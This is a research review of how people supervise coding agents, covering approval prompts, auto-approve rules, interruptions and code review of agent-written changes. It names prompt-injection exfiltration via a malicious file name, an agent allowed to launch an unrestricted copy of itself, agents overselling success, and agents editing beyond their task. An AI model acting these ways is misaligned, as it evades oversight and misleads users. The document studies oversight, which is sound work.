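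Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning so that its visual cues steered people towards the safe choice, and the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. Google could do this because it wanted people to turn back whenever the warning appeared. Most approval requests should be granted, so a design that pushed reviewers towards refusing would mainly produce more mistaken refusals. Refusing an agent's action also interrupts the reviewer's own work, whereas leaving a suspicious website causes little disruption when another site will do. A similar design could suit the few requests that a guard flags on good grounds, provided that its flags are right often enough for people to keep trusting them.

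## Usage records from coding agents

Companies that make coding agents can observe people answering approval requests for months in their own projects, with their own files at stake. No experiment has reproduced these conditions, and the companies have published only a little of what they observe. The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic mentions it in one sentence of a post about automated review, to help explain why it wanted an alternative to prompts.

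Anthropic did not break the figure down by risk, so it is unclear whether users accept deletions as readily as test runs. It also did not report reading times or how many harmful requests users approved. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* repeats the figure and adds that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, and that approval fatigue appeared within weeks, but it gives no measurements of attention. Cursor, which has its own coding agent, makes the same claim without figures and adds that the problem gets worse when engineers run several agents in parallel.

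In August 2026, Anthropic reported a newer approval rate of 97%. If both figures measure the same thing, refusals fell from 7% of prompts to 3%. Users may have become less careful, newer models may have proposed fewer bad actions, or different people may have been answering the prompts once auto mode became available.

An average over all prompts also doesn't show how people differ. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 20.6% of surveyed practitioners said they approve by default. If such people answered a fifth of all prompts and approved them all, the approval rate for everyone else would be about 91%.

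### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and that two reviewers each refuse 70 requests. Both have an approval rate of 93%. One reads carefully and catches nine of the harmful requests. The other refuses at random and catches 0.7 on average.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 930 | 930 |
| Harmful requests refused | 9 | 0.7 |
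| Harmful requests approved | 1 | 9.3 |
| Harmless requests refused | 61 | 69.3 |

A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of these requests, more than either of them. An approval rate proves that a reviewer missed something only when harmful requests outnumber refusals. If 100 of the 1,000 requests were harmful, someone who refused 70 must have let at least 30 through. If 10 were harmful, the same person could have missed anywhere from none to all of them.

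OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex shows that a reviewer can approve nearly all requests and still check them effectively. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it approves about 99% of requests in OpenAI's internal use. In a synthetic test of overreach actions, it refused 90.3%. A person who approved 99% of requests would probably appear to be approving them without checking.

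A change in the approval rate is just as ambiguous. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the consequence view lowered the overall approval rate from 73% to 55%. That drop alone could have reflected a general reluctance to approve requests. Only the separate counts for unsafe and legitimate requests showed that it reflected more than a general reluctance.

A software maker could begin to tell the two reviewers apart by recording how long they spend on requests of different risk. The careful reviewer should spend longer on a deletion than on a file listing, while the random one should spend about the same time on both. Review time is an imperfect guide, since people in the experiments sometimes spent minutes on an answer and still missed the error.

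Planted bad requests would give a clearer answer. Out of ten, the careful reviewer would refuse nine on average and the random one fewer than one. Anthropic's paid testers blocked 13.6% of planted commands overall, while random refusals at a 3% rate would have blocked about 3%. The testers therefore seem to have noticed something, but after fifty or more prompts they blocked roughly 5%, which is not far above 3%. This comparison assumes that the testers refused ordinary prompts about as often as Claude Code users do, and Anthropic did not publish the testers' rate.

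Later reversals would also help distinguish the careful reviewer from the random one. The careful reviewer's 930 approvals contain one harmful action and the random reviewer's contain about nine, so the random reviewer should more often have to restore a file or undo a change soon after approving it. However, people can't reverse harm they haven't noticed, and some harm can't be reversed. Refusals would help too, because someone who refuses at random will often have to allow the same command a minute later.

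Anthropic has published one set of figures on serious harm in sessions with manual approval. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that allow such use of their data. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had taken a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for flagged sessions in auto mode was 2.4%.

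Anthropic did not report how many requests the sessions contained or how many harmful ones people refused, so neither percentage is a miss rate. Some of the harmful actions may have run under a standing rule, so that nobody saw a prompt. The comparison between the modes depends on how the safety systems choose sessions. If they flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's percentage will be lower even if it is no safer.

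### Requests that people never see

Users who find prompts tiresome can stop receiving them, and the approval rate then no longer counts the actions the agent takes without asking. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allows certain shell commands by June 2026, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules allowed any shell command or any script in a language such as Python. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

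The sessions without checks produce no prompts, so the people least inclined to read prompts may be underrepresented in both the 93% and the 97%. Standing rules, however, lower the approval rate, much as remembered decisions can lower click-through rates for browser warnings. A better measure would be the share of all consequential actions that a person examined beforehand, but none of these companies has published that figure.

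OpenAI has found the same kind of rule among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues write that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file gave the agent permanent permission to launch another copy of Codex with its restrictions switched off.

Trębacz and colleagues also report that few actions need approval. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval. The automated reviewer allowed 713 and refused seven. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

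If people had answered all 720 requests and accepted 93%, they would have refused about 50. The sevenfold difference is only suggestive, because the 93% comes from another company's product. But people may refuse many harmless requests because they want the work done differently, which would explain the difference. The careful reviewer in the example above also refused 61 harmless requests, and each refusal may have been reasonable.

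Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That may be true, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for a revision. Still, the difference shows that users don't accept every dialog by reflex.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

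Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Interruptions also become more common. Users with around 10 sessions stop the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users do so in about 9%. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

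Both findings come from interactive sessions of people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These are unusually heavy users, and many of the people with 10 sessions will never reach 750, so some of the difference between the groups may have existed from the start. To show that individuals change, Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time.

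At the time, Claude Code required approval by default. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in auto-approve as a sign of growing trust, but acknowledges that some of it may come from people adjusting the product to preferences they already had.

Anthropic counts interruptions per turn, and longer turns offer more occasions to interrupt. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, the agent took about 5 actions per prompt when the user appeared to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user appeared to be an expert. If actions per prompt differed as much between new and experienced Claude Code users, interruptions would fall with experience from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions, even though they rise per turn.

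However, after adjustment for the type of work and several other factors, each of the four steps from novice to expert added only 9% more actions, or about 41% in total. At that rate, interruptions per action would rise by more than a quarter. Expertise at a task is not the same as experience with Claude Code, so it remains uncertain from these calculations whether interruptions per action rise or fall with experience.

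Anthropic attributes the rise in interruptions mainly to a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before it runs and rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation can be tested. If the chance of an interruption depends only on whether auto-approve is on, and all sessions have the same number of turns, then users would have to interrupt 21% of auto-approved turns and 1% of the others for the interruption rate to rise from 5% to 9% as auto-approved sessions go from 20% to 40%.

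A gap that large seems unlikely, so something else probably contributes. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may be better at judging when to intervene and may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It has not published separate interruption rates for the two modes.

Many interruptions also have little to do with catching bad actions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32% also held for experienced users, they would interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

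Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's employees fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The wider group of users showed the opposite trend, but both can be true because the employee figures track interventions per session over time, while the customer figures compare interruptions per turn among people with different amounts of experience. The doubled success rate makes it plausible that employees stepped in less because the agent needed less help. But Claude judged whether each session succeeded, and it could easily have counted a session as a success despite a harmful side effect that nobody noticed.

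### Erosion or a different kind of supervision

These records may show that people check less over time, as they tire of prompts or get used to them, approve nearly everything, and eventually switch the prompts off. Another interpretation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene. Anthropic favoured the second interpretation in its February study and concluded that experienced users are not necessarily giving up oversight.

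The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. This figure has the same weakness as the approval rate, because a person who didn't interrupt a turn may have watched it closely and found nothing wrong, or may not have been watching at all.

An increase in interruptions may not make up for the refusals that auto-approve eliminates. Suppose each turn under per-action approval brings three requests. If each request has an independent 7% chance of being refused, about 20% of turns contain a refusal, and if the chance is 3%, about 9% do. After switching to auto-approve, the user would have to interrupt an additional 20% or 9% of turns to stop the agent as often. They might not need to stop it that often, because many of the refusals were probably unnecessary.

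Some actions also finish too quickly for a person watching to stop them. A command that deletes branches from a server can finish in a second, before anyone has read it, and an interruption can then only prevent the next action. Even attentive watchers therefore need another safeguard for actions that are quick and irreversible. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so a safeguard limited to those would rarely interrupt people.

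Anthropic found that people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, which gives little support to the idea that people save their attention for the hardest cases. Involvement may be lower on complex tasks because approving each step is less practical in a long task and because experienced users take on more of the complex work. Complexity is also different from risk, so the finding doesn't rule out well-calibrated trust.

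Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and its interpretations have supported fewer prompts. In February it advised against rules requiring people to approve every action. In August, when it made auto mode the default, it described a 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click reflexively. It has been less consistent about whether watching the agent is an adequate replacement. In its post on containment, Anthropic described watching as fallible too, because users must be technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off course, which is harder with several agents at once. Outsiders can't check the underlying logs, and Claude did much of the classification.

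*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check from independent logs. It covers almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them from Claude Code, from open-source developers who chose to make their session logs public. Users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of Claude Code turns, depending on how the developer and the agent split the coding. The rate was stable over time, although the share of all sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code grew from under 20% to over 50% in eight months.

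This is evidence against a general collapse in supervision, at least among early adopters who work in public. It is weaker evidence that users exchanged checking commands beforehand for interrupting the agent, because they did not interrupt much more as they handed it more of the coding. Baumann and colleagues' measures of oversight do not include answers to approval requests, so the logs can't show whether the users who interrupted had stopped checking commands beforehand.

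Much of the supervision in these logs takes place after the agent has finished. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts, and they did so about as often when the agent wrote all the code. These users were clearly looking at the results, but that doesn't reveal every fault. An automated scan found 0.47 newly introduced security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.15 when people and the agent shared the writing. Less careful checking may not be the cause, since the projects may have differed in other ways.

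Baumann and colleagues also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. In Anthropic's data, the agent asked more often than people interrupted, particularly on complex tasks. The difference matters because users who stop approving individual steps may be counting on the agent to ask when it is unsure. They also rely on its reports. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that found agents oversold their success in 1.8% of the same sessions.

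Anthropic could test the two readings by following the same users as they switch from per-action approval to auto-approve and measuring what share of overreach actions they stop, by any means, before damage occurs. If users check less as they gain experience, that share should fall. If they have only changed how they supervise, it should hold steady, except for actions that finish too quickly to stop. The timing of interruptions would also help, because attentive users should interrupt soon after a risky step appears, while users who only glance at the screen occasionally would interrupt at times mostly unrelated to risk.

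Real overreach actions are too rare and too hard to label to give a quick answer, so the company would probably have to show volunteers planted actions without running them. It would also need to record whether the session was visible on the screen when each action appeared, because a user in another window would have had no chance to step in.

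## Code review of agent-written changes over time

Code review provides a longer record of the same people checking agents' work, because reviewers on public projects leave dated comments and decisions under their own usernames. A pull request is a proposal to merge a finished set of changes into a project's code. Other developers review it by commenting on specific lines, asking for changes or approving it, usually before the merge.

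Approving finished code is in some ways easier than approving an action beforehand. The reviewer can run the code and its tests, and can reject the change without harm because it hasn't reached users yet. Even after a merge, the team can undo the change with another pull request, called a revert. But the reviewer may face hundreds of lines at once instead of a single command, and the agent can keep adding changes to the review queue without waiting for an answer. Code review can show how people's checking of agents changes over months, but because of these differences, the findings may not apply to approval requests.

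### 400 reviewers over seven months

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Haoran Yu and six colleagues used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin submitted to open-source projects between January and July 2025. They analyzed 11,429 reviews by the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time between a pull request being opened and reviewed rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

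The researchers also sorted the reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience at the time. The table compares the first and last tenths.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without a verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

These approval rates look low next to the 93% for Claude Code's permission prompts because most reviews give no verdict. Among reviews that gave one, the approval rate rose from 71% to 88%.

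A pull request can receive several reviews, so the approval rate also depends on how many rounds of comments come before an approval. There were 2.3 other reviews for each approval in the first halves and 1.7 in the second halves. Reviewers might have approved the same pull requests in the end, but in fewer rounds. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found in the same collection that people who take part in reviews often steer the agent rather than evaluate its code. If developers get better at instructing agents from the start, they will write fewer comments such as "also update the tests", and the share of approvals will rise even if they read the code just as closely. Duma and colleagues also found that most agent-written pull requests get no review, and the approval rate leaves these out.

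The average shift is very unlikely to be due to chance, but individual trends are noisy. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. Half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so splitting each person's reviews in two leaves batches of about eight at most. For a reviewer with a steady approval rate of one in three, two batches of eight would often differ by 20 percentage points or more. A team that audits reviewers for long runs of approvals, as the researchers suggest, would therefore flag some people whose habits hadn't changed.

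The longer delay is weak evidence of how long anyone spent reading, because it includes nights, weekends and time in the queue. If someone reviews a pull request twice, the delay for the second review also includes the whole first round. The researchers suggest that a growing backlog caused the longer delay.

### What the controls rule out

Agents may have written better code in July than in January, so the researchers checked whether approvals rose with reviewers' experience or with the date. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a model that predicted approval from the review's place in that person's sequence of reviews and from its date. Approval became more likely with experience for 65% of reviewers and with later dates for only 46%, so the researchers concluded that experience drives the trend.

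This is weak evidence, because within one person's record experience and date rise together, and a model with about 17 reviews can hardly separate them. Comparing people who started at different times would work better. If one person's tenth review was in March and another's was in June, both had the same experience, but the second may have been reviewing the work of a better agent.

Smaller changes don't explain the rise either, since the median pull request got no smaller over the seven months. Code quality may still have changed, because pull requests of the same size can contain different numbers of faults.

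The researchers then collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agents' work less often than people's (30.7% of reviews compared with 37.8%). By June, they approved agents' work about 10 percentage points more often, and approvals of human work had fallen to 29.1%. So reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone. But the same pattern would also appear if agents had improved and people had not. Human-written pull requests may also have become harder, if developers increasingly gave easy work to agents.

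The decline for human work is also uncertain. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviews, describes approvals of human work as having no clear direction.

Separate results for each agent don't settle whether the reviewers or the agents changed. Approvals rose by 9.1 points for Copilot and 3.8 for Devin, and hardly changed for Codex and Cursor. Only Copilot's increase was clearly distinguishable from zero. Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, the average increases for Copilot, Devin and Codex were all between 8.7 and 9.8 points. The researchers took this similarity as a sign that the reviewers, rather than any one agent, had changed. However, these averages come mostly from different people, and the agents could all have improved, since they all received updates during 2025.

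### Fewer comments, but not shorter ones

The researchers' main argument for habituation, rather than justified trust, is that reviewers put in less effort as they approved more. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote about half a comment less per review than before, while those with a stable rate wrote about as many comments as before.

But approvals and comments are partly alternatives, since a reviewer who finds a problem comments on it and one who finds none approves. Suppose that approvals never came with inline comments and that other reviews averaged 1.4. The rise in approvals from 27.9% to 42.4% would then reduce the average from 1.01 comments per review to 0.81, nearly the whole observed decline, even if each kind of review was as careful as before. Some approvals do come with comments, so the real effect is probably smaller, but the study doesn't give separate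 figures for approvals and other reviews.

In the follow-up, Yu and colleagues tested whether the comments themselves got worse. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific code, and how often they included a question or a request for a change. None of the four measures declined with experience. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last.

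This is compatible with the earlier drop in words per review, because that figure is the number of comments per review multiplied by their average length. In the first tenth, 1.01 comments of 17.6 words make about 18 words per review, and in the last, 0.79 comments of 17.5 words make about 14. Both totals are close to the figures in the first study. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but their comments were as long and as specific as before.

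The result makes it less likely that reviewers were rushing out vague comments to clear the queue. It can't show whether they overlooked more, because reviewers who don't read a change usually don't comment on it. The measures may also be too coarse for comments this short, half of which had 11 words or fewer.

Yu and colleagues found that most people's later comments differed from their earlier ones more than they would have if the same comments had been randomly reshuffled. The changes had no common direction across people, and may have occurred only because people were reviewing different parts of a project by then.

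The follow-up also found that approvals rose gradually, hardly changing over the first four tenths of a person's reviews. In the brain scans by Anderson and colleagues, people's response to a warning dropped most sharply the second time they saw it. The gradual rise in approvals fits slowly growing trust or slowly improving agents somewhat better than rapid habituation. However, the first tenth of a person's reviews can contain five or more reviews, which would hide a quick change at the start. The follow-up is not an independent replication, because both studies use the same 400 people and the same reviews.

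### Better code or weaker review

Neither study had a measure of how good the agents' code was, and without one, a falling refusal rate has no single explanation. If q is the share of pull requests with a serious fault and s is the share of those faults that reviewers catch, then

share refused because of a fault = q × s

share merged with a fault = q × (1 − s).

The table shows three ways in which refusals could fall from 30% to 15%. The numbers are invented.

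| | Before | Better code | Weaker review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with a serious fault (q) | 40% | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Faults that reviewers catch (s) | 75% | 75% | 37.5% | 60% |
| Refused because of a fault | 30% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Merged with a fault | 10% | 5% | 25% | 10% |

The project merges half as many faulty changes as before if only the code improves, but two and a half times as many if only review weakens. Reviewers refuse the same number of changes in both cases, and they could also leave the same number of comments, since they comment on the faults they find. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to measure something besides the reviewers' decisions.

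Researchers could plant faults and count how many the reviewers catch. They could also give experienced developers a mixture of old and recent pull requests, with the dates and earlier reviews removed, and have them count the faults. Or they could trace later failures back to the changes that caused them, which gives the share of changes merged with a fault. Together with the refusals, that share is enough to work out both q and s. All three methods take a lot of work, so researchers often count reverts instead.

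### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues estimate that AI use accounts for a roughly 1.5-fold increase, though developers chose when and how much to use it.

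The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments per month, but gave twice as many approvals without comment. Reviewers seem to have spread the same amount of effort over more work, as the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off predicts. If they had grown tired or careless, the number of reviews with comments could have fallen, but it held steady. However, He and colleagues had no record of reading time, and a developer can read a change closely without commenting on it.

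The company also caused part of the decline when, late in the study, it began sending some pull requests through automated review and approval without requiring a person to look at them. This relieved the queue for other pull requests less than one might expect. Among pull requests that received a commented human review, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to completion in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge in volume.

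*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports a similar pattern in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of the earlier rate on pull requests with traceable AI use. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose to about 2.8 times its earlier level. The same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code would have lowered the rate to about 35%, so reviewers may have written as many comments as before.

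On pull requests without detected AI use, comments per thousand lines also fell, to 46% of the earlier rate. This suggests that reviewers checked human-written code less thoroughly too, contrary to the conclusion of *Habituation at the Gate*. But agents had probably written some of this code, since Bodkin and colleagues could detect only AI use that left a trace.

### What flat reverts can show

Despite the thinner review, He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, drifting from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts fell slightly.

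The merge rate says little about whether review has weakened, because it depends on the reviewers whose care is in question. Reverts are more useful because they happen after review and roughly count the merged faults that someone noticed. In the table above, the share of faulty merges rises from 10% to 25% if review weakens and the code stays the same. Reverts should then rise about as steeply, if developers notice and revert the same proportion of faults as before. If reverts stay flat, that is evidence that review has not collapsed, unless something else offset the collapse.

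A steady share of faulty merges doesn't show that review is as good as it was. In the table's last column, reviewers catch a smaller share of the faults, but the agent makes fewer, so the share of faulty merges stays at 10%. The team has no more trouble than before, but it depends more on the agent. If the next model is worse, the reviewers will catch fewer of the additional faults than they once would have.

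Revert counts also miss many faults, because developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, particularly when other code depends on it. He and colleagues estimate that individual developers' bug fixes grew to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all their pull requests. That would raise the share of fixes from about one pull request in seven to one in five. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs that developers finally had time for or new ones that agents introduced. Some of the increase may also come from AI tools writing titles that are easier to classify.

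The researchers also checked whether developers opened a pull request to fix a bug in the same project within two weeks of merging AI-written code. Developers were no more likely to do so than to open one for a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the data did not show whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

These counts omit faults that nobody has noticed. A security weakness can sit in the code for years, and the code can become harder to maintain without any single change being worth reverting. People also find some faults by reading code, so reverts can stay low just because people are reading less. Even if the revert rate stays the same, 3.1 times as many pull requests would mean about three times as many reverts for the company to deal with.

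### Whether reviewers treat agents' code differently

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) extends the AIDev collection with human-written pull requests from the same projects. It distinguishes between pull requests that an agent submitted through its own account and those that a person submitted after working with an agent. The table shows the averages for merged pull requests. Neither of the two groups of people had contributed code to the project before.

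| Who submitted the pull request | Comments | Reviews | Days to merge | No feedback from another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent from its own account | 3.25 | 3.21 | 2.42 | 2% |
| Newcomer working with an agent | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 87% |
| Newcomer working alone | 2.99 | 5.52 | 3.68 | 23% |

Projects merged newcomers' work with agents in just over four hours on average, mostly without a comment from anyone else. This reverses the usual pattern, in which projects tend to check newcomers' work more than that of established members. But reviewers don't approve everything an agent writes. Pull requests from an agent's own account received as many comments as human ones, and projects merged only 55.3% of them.

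The person who worked with the agent may have checked the code before submitting it, and other developers may have relied on that check, which would be the shortcut "It has been checked earlier by someone else". Gao and colleagues suspect that these pull requests were mostly easy, but they did not examine the tasks or the quality of the code. Merging simple changes quickly and with few comments can be sensible.

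Other comparisons also do not show that reviewers are generally more lenient towards agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones on average, but that pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than human ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code across 278,790 review conversations. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer from first review to merge.

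Reviewers may start out more suspicious of agents than of people. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests. In *Habituation at the Gate*, reviewers initially approved agents' work less often than people's. Some of the later rise in approvals could therefore come from reviewers losing unwarranted suspicion. But that can't explain the whole rise if reviewers really were approving agents' work 10 points more often than people's by June.

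None of these comparisons separates reviewers' attitudes from differences in the code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) separated the two by showing some participants passages labelled as the work of an AI tool and showing others the same passages without the label. They tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code before today's coding assistants existed.

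Participants looked longer at labelled code. The label added about 5 seconds to the 15 they spent on a six-line passage, and about 15 seconds (60%) to the time they spent on a 25-line passage. The distance their eyes jumped between points did not change. Khojah and colleagues use short jumps as a sign of close reading, so they concluded that participants took more time without being more thorough. Many participants, however, said they had checked the labelled code more carefully.

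That conclusion depends on the measure. Someone who looks at each line for longer may well be thinking harder about it, and Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults. The label also included the instruction that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used this instruction in their review, so some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the two.

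The experiment lasted about an hour, so it can show how people treat AI-written code at first, but not whether they still give it extra attention after a few hundred reviews. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files but did not score whether participants found them, so it isn't known whether the extra seconds helped participants find any.

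## Interviews, surveys and incident reports

Interviews and surveys can supply the reasons for people's decisions, which logs and review comments don't record, but only as far as people know their reasons and will admit to them. Incident reports describe some of the decisions that went wrong.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Larissa Salerno and four colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Eight survey respondents said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so only the other 107 answered the questions about approvals.

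### Saving effort on what looks routine

| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
| Look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |
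| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

The first five answers add up to 159%, so many people chose more than one. They may read some requests carefully and skim others. One interviewee skims requests but slows down when something is unfamiliar. Another pays "much closer attention" when a request would let the agent write something, especially if they did not expect it.

People check selectively, putting more effort into requests that look dangerous than into those that look routine. This roughly matches the value-of-checking calculation.

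Respondents set similar limits. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 56.1% would never give an agent administrator rights. One interviewee who is wary of deletions also relies on backups and git to undo mistakes.

A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee used to worry about permissions but stopped caring because the agent kept asking for similar ones. This could be habituation or trust built up over a long run of harmless requests, and the interviewee may not know which.

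In the survey, 31.8% of respondents said they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably several times. Several successes are weak evidence for calibrating trust, since even ten clean checks in a row rule out only error rates above about 26%.

One interviewee also cited time pressure, saying that with three hours left to deliver something, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. In the survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skip the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The survey combined these three causes in a single answer, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes.

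People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are. Seventy-five of the 107 respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 51 said they read requests carefully, so at least 24 said the first but not the second. Some of them may read selectively and reasonably count that as paying attention.

Anthropic's paid testers blocked 13.6% of planted commands. If 47.7% of them had read every request carefully and nobody else had blocked anything, the careful readers would have blocked fewer than 30% of the planted commands they saw. So either fewer people read carefully than say they do, or careful reading often fails to reveal the danger. This comparison is rough because the testers were not the people who said they read carefully, and they worked under different conditions.

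Self-reports are not always inflated, though. In the Android study by Felt and colleagues, the share of people who said they had looked at an app's permissions almost matched the share the researchers saw looking. But that survey asked about one recent occasion, while Salerno and colleagues asked about general habits, a question that makes it easier to give a flattering answer.

### When a dangerous request looks ordinary

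Selective checking depends on what a reviewer can tell at a glance. The command "python3 setup.py" runs a script that installs many Python projects. A reviewer who has approved it dozens of times sees the same text each time, whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a demonstration in which security researchers used a malicious file name to make GitHub Copilot run a setup.py that sent system files to an attacker's server.

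A request to build a project can leave out just as much about what will run. The command "cargo build" compiles a program written in the Rust language and may also run scripts from libraries that other people wrote. If an attacker has tampered with one of those libraries, its script can read the user's login keys while the approval request shows only the familiar build command.

A reviewer learns no more from studying such a request for a minute than from glancing at it, because the text contains no further information. To learn more, the reviewer has to open the script, and for a build that could mean opening the scripts of every library the project uses. Few people will do this for a command they run every day.

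This can remove much of the benefit of reading selectively. In the earlier example, reading only the 30 risky requests out of 300 gave four fifths of the benefit of reading them all. If half of the harmful actions among those 30 had looked routine instead, reading selectively would have given only two fifths.

Harmless commands can also look complicated. Codex can wrap even a simple text replacement in several lines of error handling, and the longest command it wrote in one set of tests was 330 characters long. A reviewer who focuses on whatever looks complicated will closely check some harmless edits.

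The agent can't always warn the reviewer, because it may not know what a command will do either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* tested several coding agents on 11 routine jobs, such as checking code for style errors or packaging a program. In each job, the obvious command also deleted or overwrote files it should have left alone. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so an agent could often have found the problem by reading the code, although three of the commands were compiled programs without source code. Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 jobs.

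Codex ran the commands in its sandbox, where they failed, then asked for permission to run them outside it. The researchers did not count this request as protection because it showed the command but not its effects. No people took part in the test, so it doesn't show how many reviewers would have approved, but the request would have given them no obvious reason to refuse.

An agent can cause harm without running a suspicious command. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. Every edit stayed within the permissions the user had granted.

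### Careful with code, less careful with actions

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 users of coding agents how carefully they review the code an agent writes, and how often they approve each of seven types of action without close review (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

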